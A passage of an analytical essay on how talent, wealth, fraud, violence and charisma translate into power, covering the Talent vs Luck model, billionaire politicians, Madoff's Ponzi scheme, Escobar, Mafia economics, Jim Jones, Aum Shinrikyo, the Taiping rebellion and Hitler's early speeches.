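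The simulation's assumptions largely guarantee this result. Talent can't prevent bad events or attract good ones, and people rarely get to use it. In the typical run, the average person had only 1.35 lucky events in 40 years, while the luckiest had ten. Someone with a talent of 0.9, three standard deviations above average, would therefore expect to benefit from only about 0.4 more events than someone of average talent (1.35 × 0.3), which is worth less than having one extra lucky event.

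Even so, talent helps more in the model than the headline result suggests. Only about 2% of the simulated people have a talent above 0.8, so we should not expect many winners among them, just as few rulers came from the ablest thousandth of the imaginary country. In a larger set of 10,000 runs, the winners' talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing this curve by the one for the whole population shows that someone with a talent of 0.8 was about three times as likely to finish richest as someone with a talent of 0.6. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledge that talented people have better chances.

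Variations on the model show that its results depend heavily on the settings. *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model* (Challet, Pluchino and colleagues, 2019) shows that in a simplified version with only lucky events, extreme inequality appears even if everyone is equally talented, because gains multiply. *Interplay of network structure and talent configuration on wealth dynamics* (Hur, Ha and Jeong, 2024) notes that talent brings success much more reliably when good events outnumber bad ones. *The Paradox of Talent* (2023) models tennis tournaments and includes a setting for how much talent affects a match. Talent and ranking are unrelated when this setting is zero, but at the higher values tested, the top-ranked players are also the most talented.

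The simulation shows that huge fortunes don't require huge differences in ability. But the modellers chose in advance how much luck would affect the results, so the simulation can't measure how much luck mattered in real careers.

### How many billionaires inherited

Forbes counted 3,028 billionaires in 2025 and classed about two-thirds of them as self-made; the rest inherited their fortunes. The Swiss bank UBS counted 287 new billionaires in its 2025 report, of whom 91 had inherited. The term "self-made" is generous, since it covers Gates, whose family was well off, as well as people who grew up poor.

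An heir can have great wealth without having shown any ability to acquire it. If wealth reliably brought power, heirs would be powerful whatever their talents.

### From wealth to political power

Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), found that more than 11% of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. The share was much higher in autocracies than in democracies. These billionaires tended to aim for influential posts and had a strong record of winning elections.

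Money didn't necessarily buy all of these people their positions. Some politicians become rich through office, and in an autocracy a businessman may want a seat in parliament mainly to protect his company. Such protection can be necessary. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the state arrested him in 2003, after he funded opposition parties. He spent ten years in prison and lost his oil company.

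Money can't reliably win a democratic election either. Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune selling financial data, spent heavily to win three terms as mayor of New York. In 2020 he spent about $1 billion seeking the Democratic nomination for president, but won only the contest in American Samoa.

Elon Musk has recently shown how much political power a fortune can bring. Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX and is the richest person in the world, spent more than $250 million helping Donald Trump and other Republicans win the 2024 elections. In January 2025 Trump gave him the leading role in a new Department of Government Efficiency. Within weeks Musk's staff had gained access to government payment systems and helped to dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency.

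But he could do this only while Trump supported him. In March Trump told his cabinet that department heads, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss. In April the candidate Musk had backed for Wisconsin's supreme court lost by ten points, although Musk and groups linked to him had spent about $20 million on the race. He left the government at the end of May and attacked Trump's main budget bill, which Congress passed anyway. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk announced a new political party in July, but it achieved little, and by the end of the year he had reconciled with Trump and was supporting Republicans again.

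Musk has had more lasting power through things he owns. Ukraine's army relies on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In 2022, when Musk held no public office, Ukraine asked him to switch it on near Crimea so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet, and he refused.

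## Bernard Madoff and Pablo Escobar: resources gained by deceit and violence

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, gained control of billions of dollars by lying, and Pablo Escobar, a Colombian drug trafficker, did so by smuggling, bribery and murder. Neither had the protection that American courts generally give to fortunes made legally, even when the owner has quarrelled with the president.

### How Madoff's fraud worked

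Madoff ran two businesses under one name. The respectable one, which he founded in 1960, was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares at prices it quotes. It made him prominent enough to become chairman of the NASDAQ stock market. The other, an investment service for private clients, was a Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays old investors with money from new ones. It began in the 1980s at the latest, according to the criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Bernard L. Madoff* (2009).

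Madoff told clients he bought shares in 35 to 50 of America's largest companies and limited the risk with options, contracts that fix a price for a later purchase or sale. The strategy was real and fairly common, but he never carried it out. In his guilty plea, which CBS News published, he said he had put the money in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it. His staff, many of whom had little or no experience in finance, produced monthly statements full of invented trades. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he also wired money to London and back to make it look as if he was trading in Europe.

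Madoff promised some clients up to 46% a year, but most saw a believable return of around 10%, with hardly a losing month. The steadiness appealed to charities and retired people, who had little reason to withdraw money from an account that rarely seemed to fall.

Most new clients came to Madoff through people they already trusted. He belonged to country clubs in New York and Florida and sat on the boards of Jewish charities, and many of his early investors met him or his friends there. Later, much of the money came from "feeder funds", whose managers passed their own clients' money to him. They earned large fees for this and had little incentive to ask awkward questions. Madoff also turned some people away, so that an account with him seemed like a privilege, and clients who pressed him for details risked losing theirs.

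### Why a Ponzi scheme needs ever more money

Suppose a fraudster takes $100 million from investors and promises them 10% a year. At the end of each year he adds 10% to the balances on their statements, and the investors then withdraw a tenth of the new balances. In the first year the balances rise to $110 million and the investors withdraw $11 million. If no new money arrives, the cash runs out in the tenth year, while the statements still show about $91 million.

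To keep the full $100 million in the bank, he has to replace each year's withdrawals with new deposits. But the balances on the new investors' statements also grow by 10% a year.

| End of year | Total on statements ($m) | New deposits needed that year ($m) | Share of statements the cash could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 11 | 91% |
| 5 | 161 | 16 | 62% |
| 10 | 259 | 26 | 39% |
| 20 | 673 | 67 | 15% |

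After *t* years the statements total 100 × 1.1<sup>*t*</sup> million dollars, and the new deposits needed are a tenth of that, so new deposits must grow at the promised rate of return. Even if the fraudster manages this and steals nothing for himself, the scheme becomes more fragile every year. After ten years he could still pay if clients asked for a quarter of their money at once, but after 20 years he could not.

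This helps to explain why Madoff lasted much longer than Charles Ponzi, after whom the fraud is named. In 1920 Ponzi promised Boston investors 50% in 45 days. On the same reasoning, his deposits would have had to grow about 27-fold in a year, and his scheme collapsed within months. Madoff promised less, so his deposits could grow much more slowly, and they grew fast enough for at least two decades. In the financial crisis of 2008, clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion, roughly a tenth of what their statements showed. He didn't have the money, and in December he confessed to his sons, who reported him.

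### The warnings

Other people had worked out years earlier what Madoff was doing. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a Boston investment firm, tried to reproduce Madoff's returns for his employer and concluded that they were impossible. In 2000, 2001 and 2005, he sent versions of his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 reasons for suspicion.

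The SEC's inspector general told the US Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and knew of two press articles that questioned his results (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). In one complaint, a respected hedge fund manager pointed out that Madoff's returns had borne no relation to the stock market for over ten years, although Madoff claimed to be buying shares. In 2004, examiners found emails in which employees of another firm argued that Madoff could not be trading options as he described. They said that the exchanges did not handle enough options, and that nobody could imagine who was on the other side of the deals if he was trading privately.

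The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations, but never confirmed with an independent body that Madoff's trades existed. Kotz gives several occasions when it came close:

- In 1992 it wanted the records of the Depository Trust Company, which would have held the shares, but got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In 2004 or 2005 examiners drafted a request for trading data to the body that supervised brokers. They never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.
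- In a parallel examination, an official asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff claimed to have cleared there. It replied that his account showed no activity in the period, and the official did nothing.
- In the investigation that followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff asked whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. The answer was no, and they did not pursue it.

The 2004 and 2005 examinations were open at the same time in different offices, and neither team knew about the other until Madoff mentioned it. Examiners caught him in contradictions but accepted his explanations. Kotz found no evidence that anyone had bribed or improperly influenced them. The teams were inexperienced and looked mainly for a different offence, trading ahead of clients' orders.

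Several private firms had no legal power to demand documents, but they looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest. Madoff told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined him and found nothing wrong, so the failed investigation made it easier for him to recruit.

Markopolos was evidently better than Madoff at financial reasoning, since he could explain in detail why the returns were impossible. But Madoff was a former chairman of NASDAQ, and Markopolos was an analyst few people had heard of. Madoff was also good at seeming trustworthy and was willing to ruin friends and charities. These traits probably would not have been enough without his reputation and an established firm.

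### Paper losses and real ones

Madoff's last statements showed $64.8 billion in about 4,800 accounts. Most of this money had never existed. Suppose a client deposited $1 million in 1995 and her 2008 statement showed $4 million. If she had never withdrawn anything, she lost $1 million, plus whatever she might have earned elsewhere. If she had withdrawn $1.5 million over the years, she gained $500,000 at the expense of other clients.

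On this measure, investors lost somewhat under $20 billion. A court-appointed trustee sued many investors who had taken out more than they put in, and he and the government eventually recovered most of the lost deposits. Some of the money came from Madoff's bank, JPMorgan Chase. Courthouse News' *USA Hits Madoff Jackpot; JPMorgan Chase Loses* reports that the bank agreed to give up $1.7 billion, and that virtually all the scheme's money had passed through its accounts since 1986.

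Madoff controlled far less money than these totals, because he used most of the deposits to pay other clients. He diverted more than $250 million to his legitimate businesses between 2002 and 2008, and spent millions on his family and associates. But he could not have bought a company for $10 billion, even though his clients believed he managed several times that amount.

### Escobar's rise

Escobar's wealth, unlike the balances on Madoff's statements, came from real sales. He was the son of a farmer and a schoolteacher, and grew up near Medellín, a city with a long tradition of smuggling. He started by dealing in stolen cars and contraband cigarettes, then moved to cocaine in the mid-1970s, as American demand was growing. A kilogram sold in Miami for many times its cost in Colombia.

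Police arrested Escobar with a load of cocaine in 1976, but he escaped trial, and officers involved in the arrest were later murdered. Colombians called the choice he gave officials *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning that they could take a bribe or be killed. This worked well against a policeman or judge who had to face the choice alone.

The Medellín cartel was an alliance of traffickers rather than a single company. Carlos Lehder organised flights through an island in the Bahamas, and the three Ochoa brothers brought money and social connections. The partners combined shipments and shared the losses when police seized one. After guerrillas kidnapped one of the Ochoas' sisters in 1981, the traffickers paid for a private army that hunted the kidnappers and their relatives until the guerrillas released her. Escobar became the most powerful of the partners largely because he commanded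 the most gunmen. By the late 1980s *Forbes* listed him among the world's billionaires.

He also wanted to be respectable. He built football pitches and several hundred houses for poor families in Medellín, and in 1982 he was elected to Colombia's Congress as another representative's alternate. The position gave him immunity from prosecution but also made people look into his past. In 1983 the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, denounced him in Congress, and the newspaper *El Espectador* reprinted its report of his 1976 arrest. Congress removed his immunity, and he left politics in January 1984.

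### How his enemies combined

Escobar's gunmen shot Lara dead three months later. President Belisario Betancur, who had refused to extradite Colombians to the United States, then began to do so. The traffickers feared extradition more than anything, because they could not easily bribe or threaten an American court.

Escobar responded with years of terrorism. In 1989 his men murdered Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite to become the next president, and blew up an airliner with 107 people on board in an attempt to kill César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as candidate. Gaviria was not on the plane and won the election. But in June 1991, after Escobar had kidnapped a group of prominent journalists, the assembly drafting a new constitution voted to ban the extradition of Colombians. Escobar surrendered the same day and moved into a comfortable prison he had helped design. Few criminals have had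 so much influence over a country's law, though extradition was unpopular for other reasons too, so we can't attribute the ban to violence alone.

Escobar was in more danger from his own partners than from the courts. In 1992 he ordered the killing of two of them, Fernando Galeano and Gerardo Moncada, because he believed they were hiding money from him. The government then tried to move him to a stricter prison, and he escaped. Survivors of the Galeano and Moncada organisations joined Los Pepes, a vigilante group partly funded by the rival Cali cartel, which burned his properties and murdered his lawyers and associates. A special police unit searched for him with American equipment that could trace radio and telephone calls. In December 1993 the police located him during a call to his son and shot him dead on a Medellín rooftop.

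The Cali cartel sold the same drug in the same country as Escobar. Its leaders also murdered people, but they relied more on bribes and avoided open war with the state. In 1994 they gave millions of dollars to the campaign of Ernesto Samper, who became president. Open terror was therefore not necessary to get rich from cocaine. The police arrested the two brothers who led the cartel in 1995, less than two years after Escobar's death. Discretion gave Cali's leaders more time, and they survived, but they too lost their business once the state made catching them a priority.

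### Why criminal organisations struggle to grow

Galeano and Moncada's deaths illustrate a general problem for traffickers. A trafficker who suspects a partner of hiding money can't call in an auditor or sue, as a partner in a legal company could. If he ignores the suspicion, others may start to steal from him.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta, in *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993), describes the Mafia as a business that sells a remedy for this kind of distrust. A cattle breeder told him that he and the butcher each expected the other to cheat, so they both paid a third man to guarantee the sale. The guarantor needs a reputation for punishing cheats. He can also help legal businesses break the law, for example by forcing every member of a price-fixing agreement to comply.

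People who can't use the courts can also rely on relatives, as the Ochoas and the leaders of the Cali cartel did, but a family has a limited number of members. A good reputation is hard to spread when the business is secret. Violence frightens debtors, but it also attracts the police and creates enemies. Every new member might inform on the others. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), a study of illegal gambling and moneylending in New York, the economist Peter Reuter found mostly small, short-lived businesses rather than the Mafia monopoly that many people imagined.

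The American Mafia reduced the problem by creating something like a court of its own. *Returns to Education in Criminal Organizations* (Campaniello, Gray and Mastrobuoni, 2016) describes about 25 "families" under a commission of 7 to 12 bosses, which settled disputes between the families. The families did not go to war with each other between 1940 and 1960.

Madoff avoided most of these difficulties because his clients thought they were dealing with a legal business. They sent money through ordinary banks and assumed the SEC would protect them. Few people needed to know about the fraud, so it could grow to thousands of clients.

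### Does skill pay in crime?

Nobody gave criminals the Swedish army's tests and then tracked their illegal earnings, but Campaniello and colleagues did a similar study using schooling instead of test scores. They took 712 Mafia members from a list the Federal Bureau of Narcotics had compiled by 1960 and searched for them in the 1940 US census, which had asked about education and income. They compared 311 of the men with white male neighbours of similar age, most of whom lived on the same street.

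The mobsters had averaged 7.8 years of school, a year less than their neighbours. But each additional year was associated with about 8.5% more income for the mobsters, compared with 10.2% for their neighbours and only about 3% for Italian immigrants in general. More educated mobsters also tended to rank higher in the organisation.

Mobsters have good reason to lie to a census official about their income. They reported about 20% less than their neighbours, yet their houses were worth about 10% more. Campaniello and colleagues repeated the analysis using the value of each man's home instead of his income, and still found similar returns to schooling for the two groups.

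Schooling was most valuable to men charged with offences such as fraud, illegal bookmaking and tax evasion. The University of Essex's research summary *Did going to College help Michael Corleone?* (2016) puts the gain for these "business criminals" at 16% per year of school. The gain was much lower for men with records of robbery, murder and similar crimes. This may be because fraud and bookmaking require arithmetic and planning, but the study can't separate the effect of what the men learned at school from that of the ability or family background that kept them there.

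Most people who work for a criminal organisation don't get rich. Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, used an American street gang's own accounts. On average, members earned slightly more than they could have made legally, but not enough to compensate for the enormous risks. Pay was also very unequal. According to *Freakonomics*, Levitt's later book with Stephen Dubner, an ordinary seller earned about $3.30 an hour and the local leader $66. Members joined mainly because they hoped to become leaders.

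Schooling may matter little at the bottom of such a gang. Campaniello and colleagues cite research by Leandro Carvalho and Rodrigo Soares on 230 young members of drug gangs in Rio de Janeiro. The members' pay rose with experience but was not reliably related to their education.

### Which criminals we know about

Most of what researchers know about criminals comes from those who got caught. If cleverer criminals avoid prison, studies of prisoners will underestimate how able criminals are and how much they gain from skill.

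The Mafia data allow a small test of this bias. Of the 414 men whom Campaniello and colleagues found in the census, 32 were in prison at the time. They averaged 6.8 years of schooling, compared with 7.7 for those who were free, so the bias seems to run in the expected direction. But there were few prisoners, and they may have been in prison because lower-ranking members did the more dangerous work. Including them in the analysis, with estimated incomes, hardly changed the result for schooling.

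The bureau's list has the opposite bias. Its agents found new members by watching known ones, so they were more likely to notice men with many connections. Giving these men less weight did not change the result much either. The researchers could not correct for members who died before 1960.

Famous criminals are even less typical of criminals than prisoners are. We remember Escobar because he became a billionaire. Thousands of equally violent young men in Medellín died poor, which is a reason to doubt that ruthlessness alone made him rich.

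Large Ponzi schemes are less likely to stay hidden, since the operator owes more than he has and can't retire. In his plea, quoted in The East African, Madoff said he had expected that the fraud would end soon and that he could get himself and his clients out. Instead he had to continue until the money ran out, and he died in prison in 2021.

In 1984, while hiding in Panama after Lara's murder, Escobar and his partners offered to give up the cocaine trade if the Colombian government promised not to extradite them. The government refused. Gates could sell his shares and remain rich, but the traffickers needed the state's permission to keep what they had.

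## Jim Jones and Shoko Asahara: complete control over few people

Escobar paid people to obey him or frightened them into it. Jim Jones, an American preacher, and Shoko Asahara, a Japanese yoga teacher, persuaded people to hand over their homes and to work for almost nothing. In 1978 more than 900 of Jones's followers died in the South American jungle after he told them to poison their children and themselves. In 1995 Asahara's followers released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway on his orders. Few heads of government have had that much control over anyone. Yet Jones probably never had more than about 5,000 followers in California, and Asahara had perhaps 10,000 in Japan, with a larger but looser following in Russia.

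### How Jones bound his followers

In the 1950s Jones opened a church in Indianapolis where black and white people worshipped together, which was rare at the time. He later named it Peoples Temple. Many early members came from existing congregations. *Peoples Temple Timeline* describes how he preached as a guest at a Pentecostal church and drew away some of its white working-class members. In 1965 about 140 people moved with him to rural northern California. Whole families belonged to the Temple, so a member who wanted to quit often had to leave a husband or a mother behind.

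The Temple gave people good reasons to join. College-educated members helped poorer ones claim pensions and benefits, and the church ran care homes, a clinic and a free dining hall. Jones also faked miracles. At healing services his wife would take a sick woman into a side room and come out with a "cancer", which a former member said was a scrap of meat. Aides questioned children about a friend's house, which Jones then described to the congregation as if by revelation.

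Jones's demands grew gradually. Members gave as much as a quarter of their income, and many later signed over their houses. Those who "went communal" handed over all their pay and received meals, cramped quarters and a small allowance. Elmer Mertle left his job at an oil company and sold the family home to live near the Temple. Some years later he stood in the congregation while Temple members hit his 16-year-old daughter 75 times for hugging and kissing a woman friend. Mertle explained that the family stayed for more than a year afterwards because they had given the Temple their money and property and had nothing outside to start again with.

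The Cult Education Institute's *Archived Site* reproduces the findings of congressional staff who investigated the Temple in 1979. Jones kept a file on each member and used it to reveal misdeeds that nobody seemed to have witnessed. Trusted aides criticised him in conversation to see whether the listener would report it. Children informed on their parents and wives on their husbands, so members with doubts could not find out that others shared them. Members also signed confessions to crimes, often falsely, and the Temple could publish these confessions if they left. At every stage, Jones added to such obstacles to leaving, which the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki calls "exit costs".

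### What San Francisco's politicians wanted from him

In 1972 the Temple bought a building in San Francisco. The Temple claimed 20,000 members, but between 2,000 and 3,000 people attended regularly. They were a tiny share of the city's population, but Jones could tell them where to be and when. In *Jim Jones support Moscone campaign*, Kilduff calls them "a ready-made army". According to PBS, the Temple gave politicians only token sums, but it could guarantee volunteers and a crowd. When Rosalynn Carter spoke in the city during her husband's 1976 presidential campaign, Temple buses brought about 600 of her 750 listeners.

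In December 1975 Temple members canvassed for George Moscone, who was elected mayor by about 4,000 votes. A small obedient group can decide a close race, since 2,000 people switching from one candidate to his opponent changes the margin by 4,000. But most Temple members would probably have voted for a liberal like Moscone anyway. Former members later said that the Temple had also bused in people from outside the city to vote. The new district attorney, whom the Temple had also supported, put Jones's own lawyer, Tim Stoen, in charge of investigating election fraud, and the proceedings never mentioned the Temple.

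Moscone was slow to repay the favour. He first offered Jones a seat on the city's human rights commission, which Jones declined because he had held a similar post in Indianapolis. In October 1976 Moscone appointed him to the Housing Authority, which ran the city's public housing, and then lobbied to make him its chairman (Baranski, 2019, *San Francisco Housing Authority and Mayor Moscone*). Jones found jobs there for three Temple members. The office was useful locally, but it gave him far less control than he had inside the Temple.

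Jones held it for less than a year. In 1977 the magazine *New West* prepared an article in which former members described beatings and pressure to give up property. Temple supporters sent the magazine up to 70 letters a day, and several prominent Californians vouched for Jones. The magazine published the article anyway, shortly after Jones had left for Guyana. He never came back.

### Jonestown

The Temple had leased nearly 4,000 acres of jungle from Guyana's government. The settlement, Jonestown, grew from about 50 people in early 1977 to about 1,000 by the end of the year. Residents worked up to 11 hours a day, and at night Jones read them his version of the news over loudspeakers. In *Draft of Reply to Charges by Concerned Relatives*, the Temple denied that it posted guards but acknowledged that it kept everyone's passport in a central office.

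Some of Jones's closest aides had turned against him by then, including Stoen and the Temple's former financial secretary, Deborah Layton Blakey. Blakey warned the American government in 1978 that a mass suicide was possible (*Affidavit of Deborah Layton Blakey*). That November, Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate, and sixteen residents asked to leave with him. Gunmen from Jonestown followed the party to an airstrip and killed Ryan and four others.

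Jones told the remaining residents that the outside world had left them no option but suicide. One woman, Christine Miller, argued that the children should have a chance to live, and others shouted her down. Parents gave poison to their children first, while armed guards stood by. About 300 of the 909 people who died in Jonestown were children. Nobody knows how many of the adults drank the poison willingly.

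### Asahara's money and scientists

Asahara was nearly blind and had failed to get into university. In 1982 a court fined him for selling fake medicines. Two years later he opened a yoga class in Tokyo, which became the religious group Aum Shinrikyo. People often came for the yoga, and members recruited their own friends and relatives. Members paid for courses and "initiations" that promised spiritual progress. More than a thousand became renunciates, who gave Aum everything they owned, cut off their families and lived in its compounds.

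Aum locked up disobedient members and in its later years used lie detectors to look for spies. In 1989 Asahara's men murdered a follower who wanted to leave. Later that year they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer preparing a case against the group, along with his wife and baby son. The police did not solve the murders for six years.

Asahara's inner circle included a heart surgeon, a lawyer and several scientists with advanced degrees. Judging by their school records, many of them would have outscored him on a reasoning test, but he gave the orders. Their training did not stop them from believing his claims, and it made them more useful to him.

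In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers ran for Japan's parliament. Supporters campaigned in masks of his face and sang a song about him. All 25 candidates lost, and Asahara received 1,783 votes. In the same election Komeito, a party founded by the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, won 45 seats and more than 5 million votes. Soka Gakkai had millions of members, most of whom lived at home and kept their jobs, and it asked far less of each person than Aum did.

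Asahara said that someone had tampered with the votes. He predicted a war that would destroy most of Japan and leave Aum to rule it, and he put scientists to work on chemical and biological weapons. Aum had plenty of money for this, with assets estimated at between a few hundred million and about a billion dollars. But as far as investigators know, its biological weapons killed nobody. Its two large chemical attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, killed 22 people and injured thousands, but they did not bring Asahara any closer to ruling Japan. He had probably picked his scientists for devotion as much as skill, and people who depended on his approval had little reason to tell him that a project was failing.

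Aum attacked the subway partly to disrupt a police raid it expected. The police raided its compounds two days later anyway, and in May they found Asahara in a hidden compartment. Japan executed him and twelve followers in 2018.

### How many people such groups can convert

After Jonestown, many people believed that cults had a "brainwashing" technique that worked on almost anyone. The Unification Church was a good place to test this. Its members, whom outsiders called Moonies after the church's Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, invited strangers to residential workshops, flattered them there and never left them alone. The sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls that she needed about two years to arrange a study on her own terms, with independent funding and a full list of British members so that she could pick interviewees at random.

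Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reports that 90% of people who attended a Unification Church workshop did not join, and that most who joined left within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book on the church, reported that 4% of attendees were still full-time members after two years. Barker concluded that mind control did not adequately explain membership.

*Psychological induction into the large-group*, a separate study of the church's 21-day workshop programme, found much the same. 71% of the guests dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined believed the church's teachings no more strongly than guests who dropped out late, but they had weaker ties to people outside the church, such as family or a partner.

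Critics of Barker reply that 4% is a lot. Only about 1% of the people at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward to commit themselves, and they then went home to their ordinary lives. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that the workshops had an effect. But workshop guests had already accepted an invitation that most people would refuse. The church also needed 25 guests for every lasting member, so gaining a million members at that rate would have taken 25 million guests.

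These figures are about joining, and workshop guests could still go home. They don't measure the difficulty of leaving Jonestown, which was much greater. But they help explain how a leader can have near-total control over the people who remain. Suppose a group of 5,000 raises its demands four times, and a third of the remaining members leave each time. About 990 people are left, all of whom have accepted every demand so far. Their obedience isn't evidence that the leader could have controlled the 4,000 who left.

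### Hong Xiuquan and the Taiping rebellion

Hong Xiuquan used some of the same methods as Jones and ruled millions of people. He came from a farming family in southern China and failed the civil service examinations four times. Very few candidates passed, so his failures are weak evidence about his intelligence. After the third failure he fell ill and had visions. A Christian pamphlet later convinced him that he was the younger brother of Jesus and that God had sent him to rid China of demons.

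Hong converted some relatives and friends near his home, and lost his job as a teacher. His friend Feng Yunshan took the message to a poor, mountainous part of the neighbouring province of Guangxi and organised a society of believers there. By the time Hong joined him in 1847, Feng had about 2,000 converts. In January 1851 they began an open revolt with perhaps 20,000 people, and two years later the rebels captured the major city of Nanjing.

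Hong's message was the same in both places, but conditions in Guangxi were much worse. Many converts there were Hakka, a minority with its own dialect, who were fighting their neighbours over land. Bandits roamed the region, and the government, which had recently lost a war to Britain, did little to stop them. People who joined the society gained armed protection. They pooled their property in a common treasury, as Jones's followers did. Leaving was dangerous for Hakka families because they would lose the society's protection, so Hong did not have to isolate his followers in a jungle as Jones did.

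Hong also had allies with abilities he lacked. Yang Xiuqing, a charcoal burner with no schooling, became the rebels' main military organiser. Yang also went into trances in which he claimed to speak for God. This allowed him to overrule Hong, and he once ordered that Hong be beaten. In 1856 Hong's other allies killed Yang and thousands of his followers, and the movement never fully recovered. Government forces retook Nanjing in 1864, a few weeks after Hong died. By common estimates the war killed at least 20 million people.

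### A low ceiling or poor strategy

Jones's and Asahara's groups may have stayed small because one person's charisma can't control many more people than that. The demands that gave the two men complete control drove most people away and took a lot of time. Temple meetings could last until dawn, and somebody had to write and read the reports on members. A persuader who could hold thousands of conversations at once would not be limited by time in this way. Jones could not do that, and even his lawyer and his financial secretary left him.

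But both men made mistakes that a better strategist would have avoided. Asahara ran a bizarre campaign in an election he had no chance of winning, then turned to killing strangers. Jones left the country over a magazine article even though a mayor owed him favors, and by the end he was abusing drugs and saw conspiracies everywhere. Both are also famous because of how they ended, so they may not be typical of leaders with similar abilities.

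Moon's church converted few strangers, as Barker's figures suggest, but he gained much more influence than Jones did from the same kind of committed followers. He used their money to build businesses and found a newspaper, *The Washington Times*, and they volunteered for Japanese politicians who never had to believe in him. In 2022 Japan's governing party found that 179 of its 379 members of parliament had had some contact with the church. Moon gained this influence largely by asking outsiders for small favours instead of obedience, but the politicians could drop the church when it became an embarrassment. In 2025 a Tokyo court ordered its dissolution.

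Skill therefore seems to increase how many people a leader can influence much more than how many he can completely control. Hong had both an army and a large territory, but he gained them only because a province was collapsing, and he had to share command with a man who claimed to speak for God.

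## Adolf Hitler: what speeches won and what they did not

Adolf Hitler, the usual example of a man who talked his way to power, gained the most from speeches at the very start, when the organisation he wanted to control was tiny. He could hold an audience for two hours, but his party never won more than 37.3% of the vote in a free election, and it had lost two million votes by the time he became chancellor of a country of about 65 million people.

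### The speaker and the small party

In 1919 Hitler was 30 and had achieved very little. He had left school at 16 without a qualification, and Vienna's art academy had rejected him twice. He was brave in the First World War but never rose above lance corporal, and an officer from his regiment later testified that he had seemed to lack the qualities of a leader.

The army in Munich wanted to turn its soldiers against communism. It sent Hitler on a short political course and then had him lecture to the troops, which is how he found out that he was good at public speaking. In September 1919 the army sent him to observe the German Workers' Party, which had a few dozen active members. He joined, and in February 1920 he and his colleagues drew about 2,000 people to a beer hall. The party soon added "National Socialist" to its name.

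More than a dozen nationalist groups in Munich had similar programmes, and most soon disappeared. Hitler's party grew because people paid to hear him and then joined. In July 1921 he resigned when its other leaders discussed a merger he opposed. They could not replace the money and members he brought in, so they took him back as chairman with almost unlimited powers. Army officers and rich sympathisers also helped him, and he had an audience of angry former soldiers in a city that had just been through a communist revolution.

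### Defeat in 1923 and again in 1928

By late 1923 the party had about 55,000 members and its own armed force, and inflation had made German money worthless. On 8 November Hitler's men surrounded a Munich beer hall where Gustav von Kahr, who governed Bavaria, was giving a speech. The crowd was hostile until Hitler spoke for a few minutes and won it over. Kahr and the local commanders of the army and police, whom Hitler was holding at gunpoint, promised to join him in overthrowing the national government. Hitler had the crowd's support, but these men still commanded the troops and police, and once free they gave orders to stop him. The next day police fired on his march through the city, and about 20 people died in the attempted coup.

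A sympathetic court gave Hitler five years in prison, but he was out by the end of 1924. According to *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018), he decided in prison that the party would have to compete in elections, even if outvoting its opponents took longer than shooting them. Bavaria banned him from public speaking after his first speech to the refounded party. Many other German states did the same, and attendance at Nazi meetings fell.

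The table combines the election results with Selb and Munzert's count of Hitler's public speeches after Bavaria lifted its speaking ban on him in March 1927. The average audience figure includes only speeches with a known or estimated attendance.

| Parliamentary election | Nazi share of the vote | Hitler's speeches since the previous date | Average audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 84 | 1,900 |
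| September 1930 | 18.3% | 92 | 4,900 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 189 | 18,500 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 54 | 16,100 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 36 | 5,800 |

Hitler gave about six speeches a month before the 1928 election, which was a disaster for him. Over the next 28 months he gave about three a month, and his party's share of the vote rose sevenfold. His speaking ability hardly changed in that time, but farm incomes fell, the Depression began, and the last government with a majority in parliament collapsed in March 1930. Unemployment averaged about 1.4 million in 1928 and passed 5 million in 1932.

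### Did an appearance by Hitler win votes?

Selb and Munzert tested this by comparing places where Hitler spoke with similar places where he didn't. They found records of 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

A simple comparison would mislead, because Hitler mostly spoke in large towns, where the Nazis tended to do worse than in the countryside. So for each county within 10 kilometres of a speech, Selb and Munzert looked for an unvisited county that had been about as likely to get a visit. They estimated this likelihood from the number of voters, earlier Nazi results, party membership, the distance to an airfield and several other factors, including visits by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They left out counties close to a visited one, since people there might have travelled to the speech. Then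 they calculated

effect = change in visited counties − change in matched unvisited counties.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a national rise in unemployment.

President Paul von Hindenburg restricted campaigning before the second round of the 1932 presidential election to six days. Hitler chartered a plane and made 21 appearances. His share of all eligible voters rose by 5.2 percentage points in the counties he visited and by 4.0 points in matched counties he did not visit. The estimated effect of his appearances was therefore 1.2 points, and he lost to Hindenburg by 16 points.

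Selb and Munzert's results for all the elections are as follows, again in percentage points of eligible voters.

| Election | Change in matched counties Hitler did not visit | Estimated effect of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | +12.7 | +0.4 |
| April 1932 (presidential) | +4.0 | +1.2 |
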